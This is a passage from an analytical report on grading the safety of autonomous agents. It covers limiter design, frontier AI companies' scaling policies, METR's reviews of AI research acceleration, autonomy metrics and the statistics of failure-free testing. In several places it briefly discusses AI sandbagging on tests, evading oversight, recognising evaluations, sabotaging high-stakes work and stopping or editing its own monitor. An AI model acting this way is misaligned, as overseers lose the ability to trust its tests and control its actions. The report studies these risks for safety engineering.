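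Performance on the road would also be a poor basis for the level. Koopman accepts that a Level 2 car could cross the United States without once needing its supervisor and still be Level 2. The trip would not show what the car does when a sensor fails. According to the *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report*, outsiders also need the maker's description of how a feature should be used in order to classify it correctly. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) reviewed the criticisms of the levels, held a workshop with seven experts from research, government and industry, and concluded that proposing a clearly better scheme is "far from straightforward".

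The reply works when the levels are used to describe who should be doing what. It does not justify letting a maker's intention decide which laws apply, because outsiders can't inspect an intention and the maker benefits from stating it conveniently, especially as the laws get stricter. Inside Global Tech reports that on 28 April 2026 California finalised regulations that give makers of autonomous vehicles tougher permit, reporting and safety-case duties.

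Regulators can at least challenge the level a maker claims. Under the US federal policy of 2016, as described in Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, makers chose their own level, but the road safety agency NHTSA was to review the choice and tell them if it disagreed. Koopman would go further and regulate any car as autonomous if someone can control its motion through a remote connection, whatever level its maker claims. This rule is still based on design, because an inspector can find the connection without driving the car. The problem with the SAE levels, then, is mostly that they grade the maker's intentions. MIL-STD-882E has less of this problem because its categories depend mainly on safeguards that an inspector can look for.

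### What a limiter can guarantee

A design can settle most when it includes a limiter, a simple device or program that overrides the agent when a measured quantity passes a fixed value. The pressure trip on a reactor is one example. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) applies the idea to uncrewed vehicles and weapons under the name "deterministic checkpoint". One of its examples is ASTM F3269, a standard for uncrewed aircraft. Under this standard, a complex function that nobody has fully verified flies the aircraft, while a separate monitor watches for unsafe behaviour and can switch to a simple recovery function. Engineers can verify the monitor and the recovery function even if they can't verify the complex function.

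The Department of Defense also counts a person who reviews the agent's plan as a deterministic checkpoint. The case for verified limiters doesn't cover human reviewers, because nobody can verify an operator's attention the way they can verify a pressure switch.

For the valve agent, the guarantee takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose the vessel is safe up to 18 bar, and the pressure can rise by at most half a bar per second with the feed valve fully open. A trip set at 14 bar takes 4 seconds to react and cut the feed. The pressure can rise by at most 2 bar in that time, so it peaks at 16 bar. In general, the trip protects the vessel if:

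trip pressure + (fastest rise × response time) < safe limit

No term in this formula depends on the agent, so the pressure would peak at 16 bar or less however competent the agent was, and even if it were trying to burst the vessel.

The agent's behaviour matters again if the trip can fail. If it failed 1 time in 1,000, an agent that triggered it once a year would encounter a failure about once in a thousand years, while one that triggered it every hour would encounter a failure after about six weeks, on average. Design can also address this by locking the agent out after the first trip until an engineer has found the cause.

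The guarantee covers only hazards that the engineers have identified correctly. For example, a pressure trip does not protect against a setting that produces a toxic by-product at normal pressure. The arithmetic also holds only if the pressure stops rising once the feed stops, which it won't if the reaction is already running away.

The limiter must also be independent of the agent. The shared pressure sensor in the earlier example broke this condition, and a password that let the agent change the trip setting would break it too. The Department of Defense advises teams to partition safety software physically and functionally, and to minimise failures with a common cause.

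The agent must also have no other way to cause the same harm. If it controls a steam heater as well as the feed valve, it may be able to raise the pressure after the trip has cut the feed. The limiter also needs a safe state to switch to. Cutting the feed may be enough for a reactor, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its recovery function has to be able to fly the aircraft.

Where all this holds, a team has little to gain from grading the agent's behaviour for that hazard, because an inspector can learn the worst the agent can do to the vessel by checking the trip, the sensor and the valve.

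### An agent with a command line

Suppose the plant also installs a general-purpose agent on an office computer, with a command line and internet access, to analyse data and write reports. An inspector using the method of Cihon and colleagues would give it the highest score for actions, which eight of their ten applications also received. Feng and colleagues could place it at any of their five levels, depending on when it has to ask, because their example agent has a terminal at every level.

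A limiter is much harder to build for this agent. Nobody can list the hazards in advance, as the false police tip showed. A monitor on the same computer is a program that the agent might be able to stop or edit. If the office network connects to the control room, the agent may be able to reach the feed valve by a route that the reactor's drawings don't show.

The plant's operators can still block whole classes of effects without listing every hazard. If the reactor's controls are on a physically separate network, the agent can't send them a command, however capable it is. If the agent works on a copy of the data, it can't corrupt the original. If it pays with a prepaid card holding $200, it can't spend more than that with that card. An inspector can check each of these limits without running the agent, and together they may rule out the accidents that worry the operators most.

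Each restriction also removes something the agent might need for its work, and internet access is often the hardest to give up. AutoGen's default container protects the computer it runs on but leaves internet access open, so an agent inside it couldn't wipe that computer's hard drive but could still submit a form on a police website or attack a university's server.

For harms of that kind, a cautious inspector would have to assume that the agent can do whatever its connections permit. The resulting grade is safe, but a small model that struggles to rename a file would get the same grade as a large one that can find unknown flaws in server software, if both ran in the same container with the same permissions. Unless someone ran the two agents to tell them apart, the plant would have to grade both for the worst case and spend as much effort on the small one as on the large one.

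## How do frontier AI companies grade models by capability and propensity?

The frontier AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written a policy that ties a model's safeguards to the capabilities it shows in testing. They adopted these policies voluntarily, but laws including California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act have since built on them, according to the research centre GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

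### From a threat to a decision

One of the threats in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is that someone with an undergraduate science degree uses a model to make a chemical or biological weapon. A model crosses the capability threshold for this threat once it can significantly help such a person make or obtain a weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. Testers assess how much help the model can give.

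If the model crosses the threshold, the company needs safeguards, including filters that block dangerous conversations, rewards for outsiders who find ways round the filters, and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic expects these safeguards to support a strong argument that neither using nor stealing the model will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

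Every three to six months the company puts its evidence and reasoning into a Risk Report. Staff experts draft it and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with development or deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the company's management, normally hear about the decision afterwards. The decision needs their approval only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

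Frontier AI companies use steps much like those of the defence standard, but they base the grade on running the model. A model connected to nothing can still cross a threshold, because a person could carry out its instructions.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" threshold could make an existing route to severe harm easier, while one at "Critical" could open a new route. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

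The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) calls its thresholds critical capability levels. They cover similar areas and add harmful manipulation of people. Google DeepMind tests for early warnings so that it can prepare before a model reaches a level. Once a model has reached one, an internal governance body must accept a written safety case before the company can release the model.

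### Where propensity comes in

All three companies set their thresholds mainly on capability, because a model that refuses every dangerous request in a test is still dangerous if someone finds wording that gets past the refusals, or steals the model and retrains it. This reason is clearest for weapons, where the intent to cause harm comes from a person.

The risk that an agent does harm nobody asked for depends on how often it would do so, as well as on whether it can. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes propensity in areas where the company was still doing research and had set no thresholds. It defines two of these, sandbagging (performing differently in tests than in real use) and undermining safeguards, by a model's "ability and propensity" to do them. Google DeepMind's misalignment thresholds are based only on ability, specifically whether a model understands its situation and can evade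 oversight well enough that the company can't rule out its undermining human control.

Anthropic promises to describe both capabilities and propensities in its Risk Reports, and the headings of its August *Risk Report* (2026) combine the two in an argument with seven claims. The first is about capability and says that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. The next three are about propensity. Anthropic argues that it can expect little harm from the misbehaviour it knows about, that severe misbehaviour across most situations is very unlikely to have escaped its notice, and that it can expect little harm from misbehaviour confined to particular contexts. The fifth and sixth are about safeguards that would probably limit the damage if the earlier claims were wrong. The seventh is that the company has thought of enough threats, an assumption that an engineer's hazard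 list also depends on.

The argument can hold even if one claim fails, but the claims are not fully independent. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the evidence for low capability and the evidence for good propensity could both be wrong. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, so one reviewer belongs to the family of models under review.

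The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers only the most advanced models, lists capabilities and propensities as separate sources of risk. The propensities include acting without regard for the law, colluding with other AI systems and resisting changes to goals. Signatories must consider both when they identify risks, but they don't have to test propensities for every risk, because the code requires them to assess a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Their risk tiers must refer to capabilities and may also refer to propensities.

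In the code, affordances are features of how a company configures and offers a model, including the model's access to tools and physical systems and the level of human oversight. Two plants could use the same model with very different affordances. A control category depends on much the same features.

### A threshold close to effective authority

Among these policies, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) comes closest to grading effective authority, in one row of a table. The row was called "High-stakes sabotage opportunities", and by July Anthropic had renamed it "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" and kept the definition. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue a goal by themselves and hide what they are doing. A system crosses the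 threshold when these together make it plausible that it could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

Only the last of the three conditions describes the model itself. The other two, reliance and access, depend on the organisation that uses it, and Anthropic's column heading, "Capability or usage threshold", covers both kinds. A model could therefore cross the threshold without changing, if a company gave it more permissions or stopped checking its work. Anthropic expects the row to apply first inside AI companies, and perhaps later in government. Inside an AI company, a model might manipulate how its successors are trained or the evidence about whether they are safe.

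The same three conditions apply to the valve agent. Operators rely on the agent when they copy its number, and they give it access to the valve by typing that number in. The remaining condition is whether the model could plan a harmful series of settings that each look normal. The plant could investigate this by testing the agent on a simulator.

The row still differs from a measure of effective authority in two ways. Anthropic lists monitoring, restricted access and code review as remedies to apply once a system has crossed the threshold, so having excellent monitors doesn't change when a company crosses it. Effective authority already accounts for such barriers, because an agent has less control over an outcome that something else can prevent. The threshold also depends on what a system could do "if directed toward this goal", regardless of how likely that is. Propensity counts only in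 the safety argument, as one of several kinds of evidence that sabotage won't happen.

Anthropic also did not quantify "highly", "extensive" or "moderate", so two reviewers could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree on whether it had crossed the threshold.

### Why arguments replaced fixed levels

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, used AI Safety Levels, which were closer to the fixed tables of a defence standard. According to GovAI, the policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards each required, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

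Anthropic had been loosening the fixed parts of its policy for some time. In October 2024, according to the policy's changelog, it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Staff instead had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold. The company also turned an early autonomy threshold, based on whether a model could copy itself and keep itself running without help, into a checkpoint. It had concluded that such abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not call for stronger safeguards. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation of those safeguards, but would no longer trigger them automatically.

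By February 2026, tests could no longer settle whether a model had crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage, even though its policy did not require one.

Version 3.0 followed two weeks later and made written arguments the general rule. In it, Anthropic gives two main reasons for the change. It found a fixed list of controls too rigid for future models, because nobody could yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold or which safeguards would be enough. It also argued that if one company paused alone, less careful competitors might set the pace. Anthropic now keeps its own plans separate from recommendations for the whole industry,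 and does not promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't.

The technical reason is good if the tests go out of date faster than the policy, because a team that has to argue for a conclusion can use whatever evidence is best at the time. But the strength of an argument is a matter of judgement, whereas anyone can check whether a team has done the code analysis that index 1 demands. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. The reason about competitors supports replacing unconditional commitments with conditional ones, which the company could have done while keeping its fixed levels.

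### The threshold Anthropic met on expectation

The AI-research threshold is the best test so far of grading from observation, because a company has decided that it met such a threshold. In February, Anthropic set its threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. In April, it clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities overall, not the productivity of individual researchers.

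The July version can be met in two ways. Either models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress is "dramatically" faster. For the second, the company must observe or expect twice the rate of progress it would see without much help from AI, and the comparison must include the fastest rate it had sustained over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling and that continuing the trend would bring further acceleration.

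Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain rather than doubling it. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient at using it, for a ninefold combined gain (3 × 3). A year at twice the rate brings two normal years of progress, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) relays the findings of METR, an outside evaluator that read the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up factor of just under 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative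 than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but the reviewers thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR published this review on 5 November, together with an assessment of how fast Anthropic was moving by October. Its staff had spent eleven weeks with internal records and interviews, though they neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Brinsa gives the main figures:

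| What METR looked at | Speed-up over the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark index, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
| Staff polls on personal speed-up | About 12 times |

The overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks and compares progress since October 2025 with the nineteen months before. METR attributed about 80% of the increase to AI by October 2026, but this was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

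The staff polls measure something else. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how a twelvefold gain for researchers could go with a twofold gain overall. Computing power keeps growing at its old pace, so better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power supplies a factor of 3 in the 81-fold gain, which leaves a factor of 27 for algorithms. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithms have to improve three times as fast. Cotra also assumes that research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so its speed grows with the square root of labour. Tripling the speed then takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra puts the range at 4 to 9 times, and perhaps 10 once the easiest discoveries have been made. A company that graded its models by asking researchers how much faster they felt would get a very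 different answer from one that measured progress.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company had told investors that it might "imminently" do so. On 10 November it filed an amendment to its share prospectus, stating that it had decided it met the threshold. It based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that, according to a document dated the day before, Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest released model, did not meet the threshold, although Anthropic called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model, while the decision is about the direction of the company's research.

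Anthropic therefore made its most consequential grading decision partly on a forecast. It had good reason to allow for one, because a rate of progress takes months to measure. By the time the doubling is beyond doubt, the models behind it may have helped to train their successors. A chemical plant would face the same problem if it waited for an agent to cause a few near misses before raising the grade.

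The measurements could not have settled the matter anyway, because the threshold is 2 and reasonable assumptions about the same benchmark scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. More data may narrow the range, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The interpretation also depends on which models an observer has access to. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could read the data from public models alone as a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. The scores of the unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

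### A model is not a function

A plant can't use these thresholds in place of control categories, because a threshold applies to a model, or in the AI-research case to a company's whole research effort, while a control category applies to one software function and one hazard. If the plant ran the same model in its valve agent and in the program that prints the holiday rota, the model would meet the same capability thresholds in both, but the valve function would be in category 3 or worse and the rota in category 5.

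The harms also differ in scale. OpenAI's framework covers harms that cause thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the defence standard classes a single death as catastrophic. A model could be far below every company's thresholds and still cause a pressure vessel to burst. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents would not prevent that.

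A plant could use some of the companies' methods, such as describing a threat before testing, deciding in advance what result would change the safeguards, and naming the person who makes the decision. But it would have to grade the exact combination of model, surrounding software, permissions, human role and hazard, called here the graded unit. A new model version would then be only one of several reasons to test again.

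### Thresholds set by the company they bind

Critics object that the thresholds are vague and that companies write them for their own models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic's record gives this some support, since the company rewrote its AI-research threshold twice in five months. The July version rules out cases where AI is greatly speeding up research but overall progress stays level because other factors have slowed. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

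Revising a threshold can be legitimate, though. Anthropic explains each revision in a public changelog, and the July change fits the threshold's stated purpose of catching the start of runaway improvement. Keeping a badly chosen number would make the policy look firmer without making anyone safer. Mowshowitz also expects developers to act when a model is obviously risky but technically below a threshold. In November, Anthropic did declare a threshold met before its evidence on current models required it. However, it did so five days after METR's assessment, so the decision is weak evidence of what the company would have done without outside scrutiny.

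Self-grading is also a problem for design grades. A carmaker declares its own SAE level, and a defence programme proposes its own control categories. But an inspector can check a wiring diagram with little help from the company that drew it, while most of the evidence about a frontier model is inside the company that developed it.

Outside review is the best available remedy, and it has already produced disagreement. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The reviewers criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and said the argument did not account for the chance of substantial acceleration before full automation.

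The terms of access have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report using the report alone, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR saw far more for the November assessment, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers having to trust METR.

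The policy also gives Anthropic a large say in when a review must happen. A full external review is compulsory only if a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the AI-research threshold, and if Anthropic's officers, board or trust judge the report's redactions significant. The trust can ask for a review at any other time and must approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company. These protections are useful, but the trust would have no reason to ask for a review unless it knew that something was wrong.

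Engineers at a chemical plant that buys one of these models will have much less access than METR had. They can read the published reports, but they will have to watch the agent at work to learn what it does with a reactor valve.

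## What must be observed, and how much of it, to support a grade?

Suppose the plant's engineers run the valve agent 3,000 times on a simulator and it never proposes a dangerous setting. That result is evidence about one graded unit. If any part of the unit changes, such as the agent's permissions or the hazard, the same runs may be weaker evidence.

Suppose the agent in those runs could only propose settings, and the plant now lets it move the valve itself. The old runs still show what the agent proposes for a given set of readings, but not how it behaves when each move immediately changes the readings for the next. An agent that overshoots slightly and then overcorrects could make proposals that each look sensible and still drive the pressure past the limit over twenty moves. The engineers would need new runs to find out whether this agent does that.

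A new hazard can take less work to address. If the engineers start to worry about a toxic by-product that forms at normal pressure, they can rescore the same 3,000 runs for it because the agent hasn't changed. This works only if the simulator models the chemistry and the logs include the temperature. Otherwise, the runs provide no evidence about the by-product, even if the agent's pressure record is clean.

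*Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (Antsaklis, 2020) defines a system as autonomous only with respect to particular goals and uncertainties, and as more autonomous if it can reach the same goals under more uncertainty. An agent that keeps a reactor steady when a sensor fails would therefore rank above one that does so only when all the sensors work. But the definition leaves out what happens when the agent fails, which a safety grade must account for.

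### Scores that measure independence

Meakin (2021), in *Quantifying Turing*, set out to compare the autonomy of any two systems that perform similar missions, even if one of them is a person. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, gives the central quantity in Meakin's method as the share of changes to the environment that a system makes without its supervisor:

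independence = (changes to the environment − supervisor interactions) ÷ changes to the environment

If the valve agent makes 120 changes a day and an operator confirms every one, its independence is 0. If the operator confirms only the 12 largest, its independence is 108 ÷ 120, or 0.9. An operator who confirms everything out of habit keeps the agent's independence at 0, although the agent in effect controls the valve. The formula also gives the same weight to a change that warms the vessel by one degree and one that bursts it.

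Pittman's own measure is for an observer who has no access to a system's design or goals, such as someone watching an unfamiliar drone. The observer records the system's sequence of actions and compares it with the sequence a person would perform, taken from a prepared table. The score is the edit distance between the two, which is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. If a person would open a valve, wait, check the gauge and close the valve, and the machine skips the wait, the distance is 1. Pittman treats a greater distance as a sign of more autonomy and maps the scores to five levels.

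The result is only a minimum level, because an observer can't infer the most a system could do from what it happened to do. Pittman presents the measure as theory and reports no test of it on a real system. The measure would also be a poor guide to hazard, because an agent that had learned to work the valve exactly as operators do would score close to zero even if nobody supervised it. The procedure also keeps only actions that appear in the human table, so it would discard any action that no operator has ever taken, which may be the one that matters most for safety.

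Measures of skill have a similar gap. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the scattered ways researchers evaluate agents, including the Tool Dexterity Index. The index gives an agent 1 point for making the best use of a tool, subtracts 1 point for misuse and half a point for ignoring a better tool, and divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent with 99 good uses and one misuse scores 0.98, whether it misspelled a name on the rota or opened the feed valve.

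### Rating the accidents that people prevent

Robert Joslin, a former military test pilot, proposed a score that takes account of harm in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025). On a test flight of an aircraft with an AI system, a pilot or remote tester intervenes whenever the system does something unsafe or fails to do something necessary. The Pilot Intervention Rating Scale grades each intervention by what it prevented, and then by whether the pilot could follow an existing procedure or had to improvise one:

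| Consequence the pilot avoided | Existing procedure | Improvised procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience, with no effect on safety | 1 | 2 |
| Minor damage or minor injury | 3 | 4 |
| Major aircraft damage, serious injury or death | 5 | 6 |

The plant could use almost the same table for its operators. An operator who rejects a wasteful setting from a checklist would record a 1, and one who improvises to stop the vessel from bursting would record a 6. Managers would learn more from these records than from a count of rejected proposals.

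The scale still depends heavily on the person who intervenes. Joslin wants testers to check each intervention afterwards, because a nervous pilot may override a system that was about to do the right thing, and may even reduce the safety margin. Dangers that the pilot misses can't be rated at all. If the operators at the plant stop only 45% of dangerous proposals, the other 55% will be missing from their log. The ratings also only rank the outcomes, as Joslin notes of an older pilot scale, so an average of a 1 and a 5 means very little. A list of interventions has to include the number of flights or proposals it covers, since five serious interventions in ten flights are far more worrying than five in ten thousand.

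### Autonomy in ordinary use

The largest set of published observations comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. The company studied its coding agent, Claude Code, and its public API, through which customers build their own agents. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but on the API it could see only single tool calls, such as a command to run code or send an email. It analysed a random sample of 998,481 of these calls.

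| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time Claude Code works before it stops, median | About 45 seconds |
| The same, for the longest turn in a thousand | From under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months |
| Sessions in which users approve all actions automatically | About 20% for new users, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns in which users interrupt | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
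| API tool calls with at least one apparent safeguard | 80% |
| API tool calls with a person apparently involved | 73% |
| API tool calls that appear irreversible | 0.8% |

Working time is a weak measure of autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner. It is an even weaker measure of hazard, because an agent can do more harm in the second it takes to open a valve than in 45 minutes of tidying unreleased code.

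The approval and interruption rates are more useful. Experienced users are more likely to let Claude Code act without asking them first, but they also interrupt it more often, which suggests that many now watch for trouble instead of checking every step. Anthropic argues from this that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve each action, and should ask whether someone can intervene when it matters. The argument works for software, where people can test a change and undo it before release. Anthropic expects this shift in oversight to be slower, or different, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. At the reactor, an operator who intervenes after the valve has moved may be too late.

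Anthropic also had Claude rate every sampled tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then averaged the ratings within groups of similar calls. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency averaged 2.2 and 7.7. These ratings are meant to capture hazard, and most of the activity was low-risk. However, Anthropic couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test, and it advises using the scores only for comparison.

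The averages should not reassure a plant's operators much. The 0.8% of actions that appeared irreversible still amounts to about 8,000 in the sample. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, and both figures are probably too high because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic could not link API calls together, so a series of valve settings that was harmful only in combination would have looked harmless. Its privacy rules also removed any group of tasks that only a few customers performed, so a valve agent at a single chemical plant would not have appeared in the results.

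Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises, so tests before release can't fully describe it. That is a strong reason to grade all three together and to keep collecting evidence after the agent starts work.

### What a clean record proves

None of these scores tells the engineers how many runs they need. For that they can use a short calculation. If the agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers look for the highest p that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time:

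(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The result is a 95% upper bound, so an agent with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean record.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
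| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1 |

The engineers' 3,000 clean runs therefore don't rule out 100 dangerous proposals in 100,000 tasks. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't show that. For example, an agent that silences an alarm once in 10,000 runs on average has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 runs without doing it.

If testers see one failure in n runs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, and if they see two, it rises to about 6.3 ÷ n. With one failure in 3,000 runs, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 0.16%. That result is often usable, and a team that reports the failure has better evidence than one that discards the run as a fluke.

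The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the engineers ran 30 scenarios 100 times each, the 3,000 runs still cover only 30 scenarios. The agent might behave perfectly in all 30 and badly in one that nobody wrote. The bound on the share of scenarios in which it fails is 3 ÷ 30, or about 10%.

A person or program also has to notice each failure. If the scoring program catches only 60% of dangerous proposals, 3,000 runs with no detected failures support an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 ÷ (3,000 × 0.6), or about 0.17%. Engineers can measure the catch rate by planting known failures among the transcripts. The test scenarios must also resemble real use, and the agent must behave the same way in both, which it may not do if it can recognise a test.

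### Why testing can't reach one failure in a billion hours

Some equipment in civil aircraft must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule above, a team would need 3 billion hours without a failure to show this at 95% confidence. That would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the system, or about 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Two papers from 1993 explain why better statistics won't remove the problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average it would run for about 10 billion hours between failures, so testers with one copy would expect to wait over a million years for the first. Butler and Finelli then examine two apparent shortcuts.

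One approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix failed on less than 0.08% after its sixth. If the fitted trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would be so rare that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

The other is redundancy. If three separately written versions each fail once in a million runs, their failures are independent, and the system follows the majority, the chance that at least two fail together is about 3 in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

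Joint testing without a joint failure doesn't prove that two versions fail independently. If they fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely include no joint failure. A team that took this as proof of independence could rate the system as over 300 times safer than it is. A plant runs the same risk if it multiplies the valve agent's failure rate by its monitor's.

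Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what a reasonable observer should believe. Suppose the observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it will last another t hours is then:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. The observer must already have seen a billion failure-free hours to give it an even chance of running another billion.

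An observer may have other reasons for confidence, which the simplest version of the model treats as extra hours of failure-free running. Someone who wants an even chance of a million more failure-free hours but will test for only 1,000 must already have confidence equivalent to 999,000 hours. The conclusion then rests almost entirely on what the observer believed before the test.

Littlewood and Strigini doubt that such strong beliefs are usually justified. If a developer's last eight products all met the target and nothing else is known, they give the ninth a 90% chance of meeting it. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the system, which the real system may not match. Experience with a similar product helps only if someone can say how similar the two products are, and software engineers had no accepted way to measure that.

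A bad fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it was meant to remove. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to regain confidence except a long period without failures after the fix. This is especially difficult with a learned agent, because retraining a model to stop one kind of mistake may change its behaviour in unrelated situations, whereas a programmer can change one line and leave the rest of the program alone. After retraining, the engineers should start counting clean runs again.

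### Reducing the number of runs

Very few learned agents need to meet the aviation target by themselves. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that earlier testing can't bound the rate of unsafe failures tightly enough for software such as avionics. It is still worth asking whether software has to be that reliable, because it is seldom the only thing preventing a mistake from causing an accident.

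The valve agent makes 40 proposals a shift, or 43,800 a year at three shifts a day. Suppose the plant will accept one burst vessel in 10,000 years, and that any dangerous proposal would burst the vessel if nothing else intervened. The agent may then make no more than one dangerous proposal in 438 million, and the engineers would need about 1.3 billion clean runs to show it.

If the plant also has a relief valve that fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, for reasons unconnected with the agent, the plant can tolerate a dangerous proposal every ten years, or one in 438,000. The number of clean runs required then falls to 1.3 million. The valve needs its own evidence, but its maker can take that from the service records of identical valves.

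The engineers can reduce the number again by testing only the situations in which a dangerous proposal is possible. Suppose a proposal can be dangerous only when the pressure is near the limit, and only 1 proposal in 100 comes then. If the engineers simulate only those moments, they can accept a failure rate 100 times higher in the simulations for the same overall failure rate.

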